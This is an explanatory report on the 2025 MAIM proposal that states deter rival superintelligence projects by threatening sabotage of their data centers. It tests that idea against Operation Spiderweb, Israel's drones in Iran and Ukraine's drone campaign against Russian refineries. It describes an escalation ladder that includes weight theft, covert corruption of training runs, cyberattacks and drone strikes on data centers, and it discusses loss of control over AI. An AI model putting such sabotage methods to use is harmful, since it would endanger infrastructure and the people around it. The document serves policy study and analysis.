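# Drone strikes on data centers and the deterrence of rival AI projects

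## The 2025 proposal to deter AI projects by threatening data centers

Mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM) is a proposed form of deterrence in which a government that seeks dominance through artificial intelligence can expect rival states to sabotage the attempt, first by spying and hacking and, as a last resort, by destroying the data centers it relies on. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) coined the term that March and argued that MAIM already existed among the leading AI powers. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a research organization in San Francisco. Eric Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang then ran Scale AI, a supplier of training data. The paper based its case on an analogy with the Cold War and on reasoning about costs. A year later, Iran struck Amazon data centers in the Gulf, which made it possible to compare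 the paper's argument about physical attacks with actual events.

### Large AI data centers

A data center is a building or campus of networked computers with its own power supply and cooling. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry through satellite images and building permits, counts a group of nearby buildings as one AI data center if they share an owner or operator and run chips specialized for AI. The buildings are usually less than 10 kilometers apart.

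AI data centers use an unusual amount of power for their size. According to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers*, a standard Nvidia rack holds 72 AI chips in a cabinet a little over two meters tall and uses more than 100 kilowatts. That is about as much power as 100 American homes use, and ten times as much as a rack in an ordinary data center. Air cannot remove that much heat, so liquid runs through metal plates on the chips and passes the heat to rows of large cooling machines outdoors.

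Most of the pressure to build large data centers comes from training, when a developer runs huge quantities of data through a model to adjust the numbers inside it, known as its weights. The computing capacity used to train leading models, usually called "compute", has grown about fivefold a year. Epoch AI calculates that training Grok 4, a 2025 model from Elon Musk's company xAI, would have taken a single tablet computer some 400,000 years. Developers therefore divide the work among many chips that constantly exchange results, known as a training cluster. A cluster can in principle span several sites, but each long-distance link is another thing that can fail during a run, so developers have preferred to keep clusters in one place. In late 2025 Epoch AI expected that to remain the norm for two more years, because single sites were growing fast enough to hold the largest runs, though it called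 the matter "far from clear".

The largest AI data centers have grown fast. Their capacity is usually measured against the H100, an Nvidia AI chip. In August 2024 the largest site had the capacity of about 80,000 H100s, and Epoch AI found that the record had doubled every seven months since. By late November 2026 it was about 1.1 million, at Colossus 2 in Memphis, Tennessee, followed by about one million at OpenAI's Stargate campus in Abilene, Texas. China has no comparable site on record. The Huawei site at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has an estimated 7% of Colossus 2's capacity, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*.

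The compute for a single leading training run is concentrated, but the world's compute as a whole is spread across many buildings. The 86 sites that Epoch AI had mapped by September 2026 held an estimated 44% of the world's compute, and Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* concludes that most AI compute probably does not go to the leading developers.

How long a data center takes to build depends on when the count starts and ends. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* gives one to two years for a large data center and one to three for a very large one. Its *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* gives 1 to 3.6 years from the start of construction to a full gigawatt of power, roughly the average demand of Seattle. The best-known exception is xAI's first Colossus cluster, which the company finished in 122 days. By November 2026, the largest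 sites were going from empty land to first operation in under two years. Where it lacks better evidence, Epoch AI assumes that 150 days pass between the completion of the roof and first operation, while workers install racks and connect the network.

Epoch AI put the cost of the Abilene campus at $32 billion. It estimates that data centers typically cost $44 billion per gigawatt of server power, including $30 billion for computing hardware. A state that lost a site of this size would lose more in chips than in buildings, and buyers have sometimes waited many months for new chips to be delivered.

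### Denial, punishment and credibility

Deterrence means persuading someone not to act by holding a means of coercion in reserve. Suppose a cyclist leaves a bicycle outside a railway station every day. A lock that no thief could cut in the time available is deterrence by denial, because the theft would fail. A camera, together with a known habit of pressing charges, is deterrence by punishment, because the thief might ride off but would face charges afterward. Both methods depend on what the thief believes. If the lock looks flimsy, or everyone at the station knows the camera is a dummy, the threat lacks credibility.

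McCallion (2025), in *Grand Strategy*, a primer for the think tank Defense Priorities, divides credibility into capability and will. An adversary must believe that the threatening state can act and that it would. McCallion adds a third condition, assurance, from the strategist Thomas Schelling. A threat must carry an implied promise to hold back if the other side complies. For example, a thief has no reason to leave a bicycle alone if the cyclist will report him either way.

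The threat to strike a data center deters mainly by denial, because a government that expects to lose its training cluster before the model is ready has less reason to begin. It also deters by punishment, because the government would lose a site worth tens of billions of dollars. A state that owns a data center can likewise try to deter an attack by denial, with air defenses or thick walls, or by punishment, by threatening to retaliate.

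### An earlier call for airstrikes

The idea of bombing a data center to stop an AI project entered wide public debate two years before MAIM. On March 29, 2023, *TIME* published *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough* by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute who expects that a sufficiently powerful AI built with current methods would kill everyone on Earth. Yudkowsky called for governments to shut down all large AI computing clusters, track every AI chip sold, and agree on a worldwide ceiling for the compute used in any training run, with no exception for militaries. He wrote that if a country outside the agreement built a cluster anyway, members should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike", even at the risk of a shooting war. The trade publication DatacenterDynamics used that phrase as a headline.

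Yudkowsky proposed airstrikes to enforce a common ban, and he insisted in his article that nobody should present the matter as a conflict between national interests. MAIM assumes that conflict and requires only that states fear each other, so they don't need a treaty or a shared belief that AI is deadly.

### The case for mutual sabotage

The paper is about superintelligence, which it defines as AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. Hendrycks and his co-authors think a state might reach it through an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems carry out AI research without human help. They point out that even a tenfold speedup would compress a decade of progress into a year. If the leading state loses control of its AI, everyone is in danger, and if it keeps control, it may gain weapons that leave a rival state at its mercy. Since the rival's survival is at stake either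 way, it has a motive to sabotage the project before it succeeds.

In the early 1960s, the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear program. Hendrycks and colleagues cite this precedent as a sign of how far states may go when they think their chance to act is running out. They use it to argue against a US "Manhattan Project" for superintelligence. They say a giant desert facility would be visible to satellites and open to preemptive attack, and that China would not wait for the project to finish.

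The name MAIM echoes mutual assured destruction (MAD), the Cold War condition in which neither superpower could launch a nuclear attack without being annihilated in return. The parallel is imperfect because MAD depended on weapons that could survive a first strike and retaliate, whereas MAIM depends on AI projects that could not survive one. MAIM's sabotage would also come before the feared event rather than after it, so a government would have to act on a forecast of what a rival's AI was about to become.

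Hendrycks and colleagues arrange the possible attacks on a ladder, from the quietest to the most violent:

| Rung | Examples |
|---|---|
| Espionage | Spying on developers' workplace messages, personal devices and facilities |
| Covert sabotage | Theft of model weights; hidden interference that spoils a training run or makes chips fail more often |
| Overt sabotage | Cyberattacks on data centers or the power plants that serve them; deletion of code |
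| Kinetic strikes | Physical attacks on data centers or their power plants |
| Broader hostilities | Large-scale attacks on many data centers; threats to assets that have nothing to do with AI |

According to the proposal, "kinetic attacks are likely unnecessary" because states should be able to achieve their aims through less escalatory means. It urged governments to improve their cyberattacks so that they could avoid armed ones, using Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's nuclear enrichment equipment, as a model. Training runs are unpredictable even without interference, so a developer may blame a sabotaged run on bad luck. This helps the saboteur avoid detection and limits diplomatic trouble, but an attack that the developer never notices does not serve as a warning.

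"Superintelligence Strategy" argues that sabotage is relatively easy because an attacker has many possible routes and the project's owner has to close all of them. A large project employs many people, any of whom a foreign service might recruit or blackmail. It runs on software with undiscovered flaws. Its buildings stand above ground, where, according to the paper, nobody can currently defend them from hypersonic missiles.

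### Buried and hidden sites

Hendrycks and colleagues argue that building data centers underground to protect them from missiles would take three to five times as long as ordinary construction and raise the total cost to several hundred billion dollars, money that would otherwise buy chips. Cooling the world's largest supercomputer underground would be hard, and enlarging it later would be harder. They cite no source for the time and cost figures, which are best read as rough judgments. By their estimate, a campus like Abilene, which took about two years to build, would take six to ten years underground, while the record size for a single site has been doubling every seven months. The underground site would probably be outclassed by the time it opened. Hackers and disloyal staff could still reach it, and rivals would have years to sabotage its construction or threaten something else valued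 by the state building it.

Secrecy also looks unpromising. Cooling equipment for a gigawatt of computing has to be outdoors, and Epoch AI identifies it in satellite images. Epoch AI also notes that thousands of workers from many firms pass through such a site, and that vetting them all is difficult. The evidence therefore supports Hendrycks and colleagues fairly well on whether outsiders can detect and locate large data centers, but less well on whether they can determine what the data centers are for. Epoch AI acknowledges that outsiders often do not know who is using the compute in a finished building, and satellite images cannot be used to tell an attempt to develop superintelligence from a chatbot service with many customers.

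### Conditions for a stable standoff

Mutual vulnerability would not keep the peace by itself, so the paper proposes several other measures. The most basic is a clear escalation ladder that all sides know. Each government should understand in advance what would provoke its rivals and how they would respond, so that nobody mistakes a limited cyberattack on one project for the start of a war. This makes each government's will to act public, which gives it credibility in McCallion's sense.

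Data centers should also be far from cities, as missile silos were in the Cold War, so that a strike would not kill many civilians. Users would hardly notice the distance, because a signal from Texas reaches New York in about 12 milliseconds, while a language model may take about ten seconds to write a long answer. Builders care far more about cheap power, which has drawn many of them to the rural Midwest and South. But Colossus 2, the largest site by compute, is in a city of more than half a million people.

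Hendrycks and colleagues want the threat of attack to press rivals into opening their sites to inspection, so that states can tell a destabilizing project from everyday AI services and leave those services alone. They compare this to the Open Skies Treaty, under which countries let unarmed foreign aircraft photograph their territory. They also suggest that AI systems might one day act as inspectors, reading a developer's code on site and reporting only whether it complies with agreed limits, so that no human inspector would learn its secrets. If inspection worked, it would also provide the assurance Schelling described, because a state that kept within the limits could show that it had.

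Hendrycks and colleagues want formal understandings that nobody will fortify large data centers, a counterintuitive condition. The analogy is to 1972, when the superpowers agreed to restrict defenses against ballistic missiles because a state that felt safe from retaliation might be tempted to strike first. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that even a rumor of fortification could alarm a rival. By this logic, an owner who put up nets and air defenses against drones for purely commercial reasons would weaken the deterrent.

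*Superintelligence Strategy* proposes the standoff as a way to buy time and to give states that want the benefits of more capable AI a reason to accept verification. The standoff is not meant to last for decades.

### The assumption about damage and replacement

The armed steps in the proposal's escalation ladder assume that large compute sites are both easy to damage and hard to replace. A strike barely delays the project if the owner can restore the lost compute within weeks, and the threat is not credible if attackers cannot get through to the site, even if nothing could replace it.

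Hendrycks and colleagues cite hypersonic missiles to show that data centers are easy to damage. Their chapter on deterrence doesn't show how difficult data centers are to replace, because it gives no estimate of how long a strike would delay a project. Epoch AI's construction times are a starting point for that estimate, but they describe new campuses on empty land. A damaged campus may keep its power connection, most of its buildings and many of its chips, and its owner may have other sites.

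Few states have hypersonic missiles. Many more governments, and some armed groups, could threaten data centers if one-way attack drones, which fly to a target and explode there, can do enough damage at a small fraction of the price. The paper proposes to keep such decisions with responsible states by controlling who gets AI chips, but those controls do not restrain an attacker who owns drones and has no AI project to lose.

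## Operation Spiderweb: Ukraine's attack on Russian bombers in June 2025

On June 1, 2025, three months after *Superintelligence Strategy* appeared, the Security Service of Ukraine (SBU) launched small, cheap explosive drones from trucks parked near Russian air bases. The raid, which the SBU named Operation Spiderweb, destroyed some of Russia's most valuable aircraft, thousands of kilometers from the front. Its main targets were the bombers that fire cruise missiles at Ukrainian cities. The SBU did not target data centers, but American commanders and defense analysts soon began to ask what else an enemy could reach this way.

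### The raid

The SBU used 117 first-person-view (FPV) drones, small aircraft that a pilot steers through an onboard camera. In Interfax-Ukraine's *SBU chief on 'Operation Spiderweb'* (2025), SBU head Vasyl Malyuk said that the operation took 18 months and nine days of work and that each drone carried a 1.6-kilogram charge.

The SBU targeted five bases. The attack on Ukrainka failed because the munitions exploded on the way, the defense intelligence company Janes reported in *Operation Spiderweb* (2025). Drones reached the other four. Dyagilevo is about 470 kilometers from the Ukrainian border, Ivanovo 700, Olenya in the Arctic 1,900, and Belaya in Siberia more than 4,000, according to *How Ukraine’s Operation “Spider’s Web” Redefines Asymmetric Warfare* by Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank.

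NIDS, the research institute of Japan's defense ministry, puts the range of FPV drones at little more than ten kilometers, so attackers have to bring them close to the target in secret. The drones then have no border to cross, and the defender has very little time to react.

A long-range one-way attack drone takes off from the attacker's own territory and may fly for hours through defended airspace, which gives the defender many chances to shoot it down. But the attacker needs no agents near the target and can try again the next night with hundreds more. In June 2026 Russia's Defense Ministry said it had intercepted 660 Ukrainian drones in one overnight attack (Michigan Public, 2026), more than five times the number Ukraine used in Spiderweb.

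President Volodymyr Zelensky quickly took credit for Spiderweb, so the raid is weak evidence on whether an attacker could stay unidentified. The Hill's *What to know about Ukraine’s stunning ‘Operation Spider Web’* contrasts his quick claim of credit with many earlier Ukrainian attacks inside Russia.

### Aircraft hit and aircraft destroyed

Ukraine officially reported that the attack hit 41 aircraft. The Security Service of Ukraine's *SSU releases unique footage of special operation ‘Spider Web’* says most of them were beyond repair and values the losses at more than $7 billion.

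Outside counts are much lower. Two US officials estimated that up to 20 planes were hit and around 10 destroyed, according to Reuters' *Exclusive-Ukraine hit fewer Russian planes than it estimated, US officials say* (2025). A senior NATO official later put the number destroyed at 10 to 13, the trade site DroneXL (2026) reported. Liang (2025), in *Russian Strategic Forces Suffer Twin Setbacks* for the Arms Control Association, counted 12 destroyed: seven Tu-95MS bombers, four Tu-22M3 bombers and an An-12 cargo plane. The SBU said it had also hit Tu-160s, Russia's largest bombers, but Liang found no evidence that it destroyed any. All the confirmed wrecks were at Belaya and Olenya.

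Part of the gap comes from the difference between hitting an aircraft and destroying it. *Operation Spiderweb*, by the Russian investigative outlet The Insider, compares several open-source counts, which range from 12 to 23 aircraft damaged or destroyed. The lower counts come from satellite images and the higher ones from the SBU's drone footage. At Ivanovo and Dyagilevo, for instance, the footage shows strikes on a radar plane and several bombers, but satellite images show no significant damage. The Insider suggests that some charges failed to explode or started no fire, or that the damage was too small to see from orbit.

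That explanation covers only some of the difference. Even the highest of these counts is 18 short of the claimed 41, and Ukraine had an incentive to announce a large number. Ukrainian government sources themselves soon said "at least 13" aircraft were destroyed, according to Masao Dahlgren and Lachlan MacKenzie in CSIS's *Ukraine’s Drone Swarms Are Destroying Russian Nuclear Bombers. What Happens Now?*. The best-supported figure is about a dozen destroyed, or roughly ten drones for each aircraft.

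Dahlgren and MacKenzie put Russia's fleet at 126 strategic bombers, so the loss of 11 comes to about 9%. Many of the 126 probably cannot fly, so Russia may have lost a larger share of its usable bombers. Zelensky had claimed that the attack damaged or destroyed 34% of Russia's cruise-missile carriers. The German officer who coordinates Berlin's military aid to Ukraine estimated that it had damaged 10% of the long-range bombers and expected no immediate drop in Russian strikes, according to StratNews Global. Russia no longer produces either of the two types of bomber it lost.

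### Pilots and software

Accounts of the raid disagree about how much the drones did by themselves. Zelensky said each of the 117 drones had its own operator in Ukraine. Malyuk said the SBU assigned each pilot a particular aircraft and gave each pilot a model of the terrain to study. By these accounts, people chose the targets and did most of the flying.

The Security Service of Ukraine says that its drones used both AI and manual control, and that when some of them lost their signal, software took over and flew them along a route planned in advance.

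Within days of the raid, Dahlgren and MacKenzie wrote that the drones "independently located and struck targets" with software trained to recognize Russian aircraft. Bondar, their colleague at CSIS, judged that the operation was "not fully autonomous" and that nobody had publicly confirmed an autonomous strike. Bondar's reading fits the SBU's account better. Image recognition may have helped pilots in the last moments of flight, but the public evidence is indirect.

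US policy defines "autonomous" more strictly. A Defense Department directive reserves the word for weapons that, once activated, can "select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". If a person chooses a bomber and plans a route to it, and the drone then loses contact and flies the rest of the route alone, the drone has navigated by itself but has not selected a target. For Spiderweb, then, "autonomous" means that software could continue with a human plan when the connection failed.

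A year later, the technology had advanced, but less than much of the marketing implied. In mid-2026, Bondar and Matt Mande wrote in CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* that nobody had fielded a drone that could do everything from planning its route to choosing how to strike. They thought Russia's V2U had come closest. Elsewhere in the article they call the V2U "fully autonomous", which suggests that even specialists use the term loosely.

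A typical FPV strike needs three to six people per drone, including a pilot, someone to watch the sensors, an engineer and a commander. The supply of skilled people may therefore limit the size of an attack more than the price of drones does, and better autonomy would loosen that limit. In 2025 the SBU seems to have preferred its pilots to autonomous software. Small Wars Journal's *Cheap Drones, Priceless Targets* (2025) draws the same conclusion from the software's use only as a backup.

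### Israel's drones inside Iran

Israel used a similar tactic twelve days later, just after midnight on June 13, 2025. Small explosive drones, which Israeli commandos had reportedly placed inside Iran months before, struck Iran's air defense radars and communications sites. Minutes later, more than 200 Israeli aircraft attacked over 100 nuclear and military targets, according to Benjamin Jensen in CSIS's *Ungentlemanly Robots*. The campaign, Operation Rising Lion, lasted less than two weeks, and Israel lost no manned aircraft, according to the Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Rising Lion's Air Offensive* (2026).

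Israel prepared for at least as long as Ukraine did. Its spy agency, Mossad, had started planning for the drones several years earlier, according to *Spectacular Drone Strikes and the Future Sanctuary of the U.S. Homeland*, a 2025 essay by Poznansky and Sand in the online magazine *War on the Rocks*.

Ukraine's drones did all the damage in its raid, whereas Israel's disabled radars and missile launchers so that jets with far heavier weapons could get through. Israel's raid is the more worrying precedent for data centers, because small drones don't have to wreck the building if the attacker can follow up with aircraft or missiles. However, few states could do that to the United States or China, and the attack would be open war.

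Jensen also thinks that attacks from inside a country make it harder to deter an enemy by announcing red lines. Such attacks give almost no warning, and they let a state climb several rungs of the escalation ladder at once for little money. This is a problem for the shared escalation ladder that Hendrycks and colleagues propose.

### From bombers to data centers

Distance did not protect Russia's bombers. Belaya is farther from Ukraine than New York is from Los Angeles, but the drones never flew past the air defenses in between. Spiderweb suggests that the remote data center sites Hendrycks and colleagues recommend would do little to keep out a determined attacker.

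The drones were also very cheap. Bondar puts the price of one at $600 to $1,000, while American University's *Ukraine’s Operation Spider Web Upended Traditional Rules of War* puts it well under $3,000 with battery and warhead. Even at $3,000 each, all 117 would have cost about $350,000. The same article compares the price of one drone with $250 million for a Tu-160, a poor comparison because no Tu-160 is known to have burned. These prices also leave out a year and a half of work by an intelligence service. But almost any government could afford the hardware, and so could many non-state groups.

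The raid's eighteen months of preparation would be less suited to an attack on data centers, because the AI industry changes so quickly. At the pace Epoch AI found, the record for a single site would grow roughly sixfold in that time. A government that started planning against today's largest cluster might destroy a site that no longer mattered much. It could instead target a campus still under construction, but then it would have to guess which project was going to be dangerous.

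The drones' small charges are a more basic problem. All 117 drones carried less than 190 kilograms of explosive in total, spread over five bases. That was enough for parked aircraft, which have thin skins and may be full of fuel, so a small explosion can start a fire that destroys the whole plane. A large data center is a much bigger target, with its computers spread over many racks and often several buildings. A few drones could certainly do expensive damage to one, but Spiderweb does not show that they could put it out of action, which is what matters for deterrence by denial.

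Lost AI chips would also be easier to replace than lost bombers. Russia cannot order new Tu-95s, whereas factories still make AI chips, though sometimes with delays.

Of the attacks on five bases, one failed on the way, and outside analysts found no clear damage on satellite images of two others. The operation was still a major success for Ukraine because what mattered was the total damage across all the bases. A government trying to stop a particular training run would need the attack on a specific site to work.

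Both raids also took place during wars. Ukraine had been fighting a full-scale invasion for more than three years, and Israel was starting a bombing campaign. Dahlgren and MacKenzie note that Spiderweb met one of the conditions under which Russia's published doctrine allows a nuclear response, yet they saw no public sign of a change in Russia's nuclear posture. This offers only mild reassurance about mutual assured AI malfunction, because Russia was already attacking Ukraine every night, while a strike on a data center in peacetime might start a war.

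### Whether others could repeat it

Many analysts thought the raid had changed warfare. *Ukraine’s Operation Spider’s Web is a game-changer for modern drone warfare* (2025), from the London think tank Chatham House, warned of a future in which "anything, anywhere can become a target". It pointed out that versions of all the technology involved are available to other states and armed groups, that open economies cannot search every container, and that civilian sites such as airports and power plants have few or no defenses against drones. The article from American University likewise called the strategy easy to copy.

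Michael Poznansky and Erik Sand, who teach at the US Naval War College, replied in August 2025 that such fears were "potentially overstated". They accept that cheap drones can now cripple important sites far inside a country. But they compare the two June attacks to the most sophisticated cyberattacks, which take months or years to plan and depend on detailed intelligence, trained specialists and many steps going right, so that one unexpected change can ruin the operation. Using the method also reveals it, so it is most useful at the start of a war. And because the drones' explosive charges are small, they argue, "even minimal hardening" may defeat them.

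This last argument is a problem for a government that wants to deter rather than attack. Drones hidden near a rival's data center are useful only while the rival doesn't know about them, and announcing the threat to make it credible would lead the rival to search for them.

Events since then have mostly supported Poznansky and Sand's view of large raids. UNITED24 Media, a Ukrainian state outlet, reports that Russia tried to stage a similar attack in Odesa. Ukraine detained two agents, who had a single drone and two kilograms of explosives, days before the planned strike. A year after Ukraine's raid, CEPA, a European security think tank in Washington, judged that the operation was not easy to replicate and that Russia was better prepared.

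But CEPA thinks smaller attacks are possible and easy to scale up. In *U.S. Not Prepared To Handle Drone Attack From Inside Homeland*, Altman (2026) describes an FPV drone strike on a US Army helicopter in Iraq in early 2026 as a similar attack from close by. An attack on one data center would need much less coordination than simultaneous raids on five air bases. It would also need much more destructive force at its single target, where Poznansky and Sand's point about small charges still applies.

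### The American response

The US Air Force's chief of staff, General David Allvin, reacted fairly calmly at first. He called the raid an "eyebrow raising moment" rather than a wake-up call, since the service already knew its bases needed hardening, according to ExchangeMonitor's *Morning Briefing* (2025). Task & Purpose's *No ‘silver bullet’ against a drone attack like Operation Spider’s Web* reported that Allvin also warned against spending so much on protection that nothing was left for shooting back.

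Lieutenant General Andrew Gebara, who oversees nuclear policy on the Air Force staff, said at the Mitchell Institute, an airpower think tank, later in 2025 that drones and other technologies seen in Ukraine had big implications for bombers, nuclear forces and "really any critical infrastructure", according to Business Insider's *The US Air Force is taking notes from Ukraine's shock Operation Spiderweb*. He considered hardened nuclear sites better placed than some others. The Air Force can do less to protect other critical infrastructure, because most of it in America is privately owned and many different authorities regulate it, as an article from the Air Force's Air University explains. The same limits apply to commercial data centers.

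In September 2025 the Pentagon staged its own version of the raid at an airfield in Florida. US special forces attacked with a mixed fleet of drones, and counter-drone troops from across the military tried to stop them. Defense One's *The Pentagon replicated a Ukrainian-style drone attack in Florida* (2026) reports that the exercise showed a need to combine information from scattered sensors, and that the services have since adopted common tracking software. The exercise also persuaded the Pentagon to focus more on long-range drones, which can damage command posts, supply centers and air defenses. The general in charge said in April 2026 that the Pentagon had committed more than $600 million to counter-drone equipment in six weeks.

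In March 2026 the head of US Northern Command, which defends the American homeland, testified that the military was defeating about a quarter of the drones it detected over its bases, up from almost none a year earlier, according to TWZ's *U.S. Battled Drone Incursions Over Key Bases At Home*. That month, unidentified drones flew over Barksdale Air Force Base in Louisiana, home to B-52 bombers. A briefing document described several waves of 12 to 15 drones, but a senator who received an official briefing spoke of only five flights, one of them by a hobbyist.

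Lieutenant General Joseph Jarrard, the deputy head of Northern Command, was asked in August 2026 whether the command could defend against a drone swarm inside the United States. He said "No," because it lacked the sensors and, in some places, the weapons. Later that month an official at Strategic Command, which runs US nuclear forces, called Spiderweb "utterly eye-opening" in an interview with the Washington Examiner (*STRATCOM official calls Ukraine’s Operation Spiderweb ‘utterly eye-opening’*, 2026). A colleague said Strategic Command was looking at counter-drone policy and equipment, but named no program.

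Meanwhile, Ukraine was putting much of its effort into drones and missiles that could fly the whole distance to their targets. CEPA cites one estimate that Ukraine launched more than 2,000 of them at Russia in April 2026 alone, many at oil facilities. These facilities resemble data centers more than parked bombers do, in that they are large, fixed industrial sites.

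## Ukraine's long-range drone campaign against Russian refineries

Ukraine began regular drone attacks on Russian oil refineries in early 2024. By late 2026 it was striking them four or five times a week, and Russian refining had fallen to its lowest level in more than twenty years. Operation Spiderweb was over within a day and depended on surprise, whereas the refinery campaign soon lost any surprise it had, and Russia could not move or hide the refineries. The campaign is therefore much better evidence than Spiderweb of what happens when one side keeps attacking large industrial sites and the other keeps repairing them.

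### Longer range and larger waves

Ukraine relies on long-range one-way attack drones for these strikes. The Ukrainian company Firepoint makes one common type, the FP-1, and has given the drone's price as about $55,000. In *Russian Oil Sector Battered but Not Broken by Ukrainian Air Attacks*, an analysis for the Carnegie Russia Eurasia Center, Vakulenko (2026) reported that Firepoint was making about 100 FP-1s a day and that about 10% reached their targets.

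On those figures, Ukraine pays around $550,000 for every FP-1 that gets through, and a year's production costs about $2 billion. Epoch AI estimates that the Abilene campus alone cost sixteen times that annual total, so the exchange may still favor the attacker. But while an armed group might be able to afford the drones used in Spiderweb, it could not afford a national arms program costing $2 billion a year.

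Ukrainian drones reached a refinery in Tatarstan, on the Volga, as early as April 2024. In July 2026 they attacked Russia's largest refinery, at Omsk in Siberia, more than 2,500 kilometers from the Ukrainian border, according to The Moscow Times' *Russian Oil Refining Falls to 24-Year Low After Ukrainian Drone Strikes* (2026).

The waves of drones also grew. Russia's Defense Ministry said it shot down 158 drones on one night in September 2024 and reported 660 for a night in June 2026. In mid-November 2026 it reported the biggest overnight attack of the war, according to *Drone attacks nearly halve Russia's November oil refining, sources say*, a Reuters story in The Jerusalem Post. Outsiders cannot check these counts, and the ministry has an incentive to exaggerate its successes. The trend is more credible than any single count because the damage on the ground has also grown.

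Vakulenko counted 26 attacks on refineries in August and September 2025, and another 26 in April and May 2026 after a winter lull. Bloomberg counted 18 refineries hit in July 2026, a monthly record at the time. The pace rose again in the fall. *Η Ουκρανία έπληξε 20 ρωσικά διυλιστήρια μέσα σε 35 ημέρες* (Golovan, 2026) cites an open-source analyst who recorded 23 strikes on 20 refineries between October 30 and December 3. On December 3, Ukraine's General Staff announced a hit on one of Russia's largest refineries, again in Tatarstan and 1,000 kilometers from the front (Rannou, 2026, *Ukraine strikes major Russian oil refinery in Tatarstan, General Staff says*).

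The International Energy Agency (IEA), which advises oil-importing countries, underestimated how much Russian refining would decline. In the fall of 2025 it dropped its assumption that refining would soon return to normal and predicted that the strikes would hold it down until at least mid-2026, according to Rigzone's *IEA Sees Drone Strikes Suppressing Russia Refinery Runs to Mid-2026*. Its forecast for June 2026 was slightly less than 5 million barrels a day, as Ukranews' *Russia will be forced to restrain oil refining volumes* reported. The agency had called that forecast cautious. It later put the actual figure for the month at 3.8 million, about 30% below a year earlier, according to EconoTimes' *Russian Refining Falls to a 20-Year Low* (2026), so the forecast was more than a million barrels a day too high.

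### Capacity hit, capacity idle and output lost

News reports describe the damage with percentages that measure different things. The largest usually refer to capacity hit, the combined capacity of every refinery that drones struck in some period. Militarnyi's *Deep Strikes in November* (2026) put the capacity "affected" that month at around 60% of Russia's total. RBC-Ukraine's *Ukraine’s strikes on refineries revert Russian oil refining to past levels* reported attacks on half of the 34 major refineries, which together hold over 60% of capacity. These figures count a refinery's full capacity even if the drones damaged only part of it and the rest kept running.

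Capacity idle at a given moment is a better guide to the damage. Reuters' industry sources estimated in mid-November that Russian refineries could process 930,000 tons of crude a day, or about 6.8 million barrels, but were processing around 400,000 tons, leaving more than half of capacity idle. But about a quarter had already been idle at the end of October, after a lull in strikes, partly because Russia has more refineries than it normally needs.

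The size of the fall also depends heavily on the starting date. Daily processing dropped 45% between late October and mid-November, according to the same sources, yet the November average up to that point was only 5% to 10% below the average for September and October. Both figures can be right because refineries had recovered strongly by the end of October. The 45% is therefore measured from a peak to a trough, while the November average still included the good days at the start of the month. Processing then fell further, to 2.6 to 2.7 million barrels a day on November 23 by the research firm Rystad's estimate, about half the level of October 30, according to Charter'97's *Bloomberg* (2026). The analytics firm Kpler estimated a November average of 3.2 million, against 4.2 million in October.

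Nobody has published a firm figure for the output lost over a whole year. Russia classifies nearly all its oil data, so analysts rely on satellite images, tanker movements and industry contacts. The available estimates for 2026, combined with guesses for August and September, suggest that Russia refined an average of roughly 4.3 million barrels a day from January to November, compared with 5.2 to 5.4 million in undisturbed months. That is a loss of roughly a sixth to a fifth over the eleven months. Drones did not cause all of it, since at least one large refinery also cut output for construction work.

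| Measure | Approximate size |
|---|---|
| Capacity hit, November 2026 | 60% of total capacity |
| Fall in daily processing, October 30 to November 23 | 50% |
| Crude processing lost, January to November 2026 | 17% to 20% |

The gap was even wider in 2025. By late October, drones had hit more than half of Russia's 38 major refineries at least once, but processing had fallen only from about 5.4 million barrels a day in July to roughly 5 million in September, according to an article on Vandenbroeck's website. Vakulenko gives a similar figure for the fall over those months, up to 9%.

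Official claims also call for caution. Ukrainian military intelligence said refining output had dropped by 55.4% since January, according to UNITED24 Media's *Russia Tries to Keep Fuel Flowing*. Even Rystad's figure for November 23, the lowest independent estimate of the year, is only about 49% below the end-of-March level.

Pictures of burning storage tanks can also make strikes look more damaging than they are. In the spring of 2026, Ukraine concentrated on oil export terminals. Vakulenko found that two weeks of drone strikes on the Baltic port of Ust-Luga hit 16 of the terminal's 54 tanks and severely damaged five. Shipments from the port stopped for two weeks, but by the second half of April, Russia's seaborne oil exports were about 500,000 barrels a day above their average for the previous three years.

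For a government that wants to slow a rival's AI project, the most important measure of an attack is how much output the rival loses over a year. If an attack disabled half of a developer's computers for a week, journalists could accurately report that it had knocked out half of the company's compute, but the developer would lose only about 1% of its computing for the year.

### Repair and repeat attack at Ryazan

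The refinery at Ryazan, southeast of Moscow, processed 13.1 million tons of crude in 2024, about 4.9% of the Russian total. By June 2026, according to Vakulenko, Ukraine had attacked it fifteen times. The refinery's record since May illustrates the race between drone strikes and repairs at a single site. The dates and repair times below come from four news reports that rely largely on Reuters and its industry sources: *Один із найбільших НПЗ Росії зупинив переробку нафти після удару дронів* (2026), The Moscow Times' *Rosneft’s Ryazan Oil Refinery Shuts Down After Drone Attack, Industry Sources Say* (2026), The New Voice of Ukraine's *Ryazan refinery reduces output after drone attack* (2026) and AsiaOne's *Renewed refinery attacks deplete Russian diesel supply as US deal in focus* (2026).

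| Attack in 2026 | Effect on the refinery |
|---|---|
| May 15 | Temporary shutdown |
| July 29 | Complete shutdown for two or three weeks |
| September 5–6 | Complete shutdown; repairs expected to take up to several weeks |
| October 15 | Fire; part of the plant stops, the rest can keep running |
| Early November | Apparently another attack; Reuters lists Ryazan among the affected refineries later that month |

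The July attack was a clear success for Ukraine. It stopped one of Russia's largest refineries, and the shutdown itself caused part of the disruption. After an emergency stop, operators have to restart and adjust each stage of the process and bring the fuel back up to standard, which takes time even if nothing is broken.

Yet three weeks is only about 6% of a year. If Ukraine had never attacked again, the July attack would have reduced Russia's annual refining by about 0.3%. Ryazan was running again by early September, when the next drones arrived. The equipment they disabled was working again by mid-October, when Ukraine hit it again. The refinery lost much of its output in the second half of 2026 because the attacks came less than six weeks apart and each repair took several weeks. If Ukraine had attacked once every six months, Ryazan would have run nearly normally.

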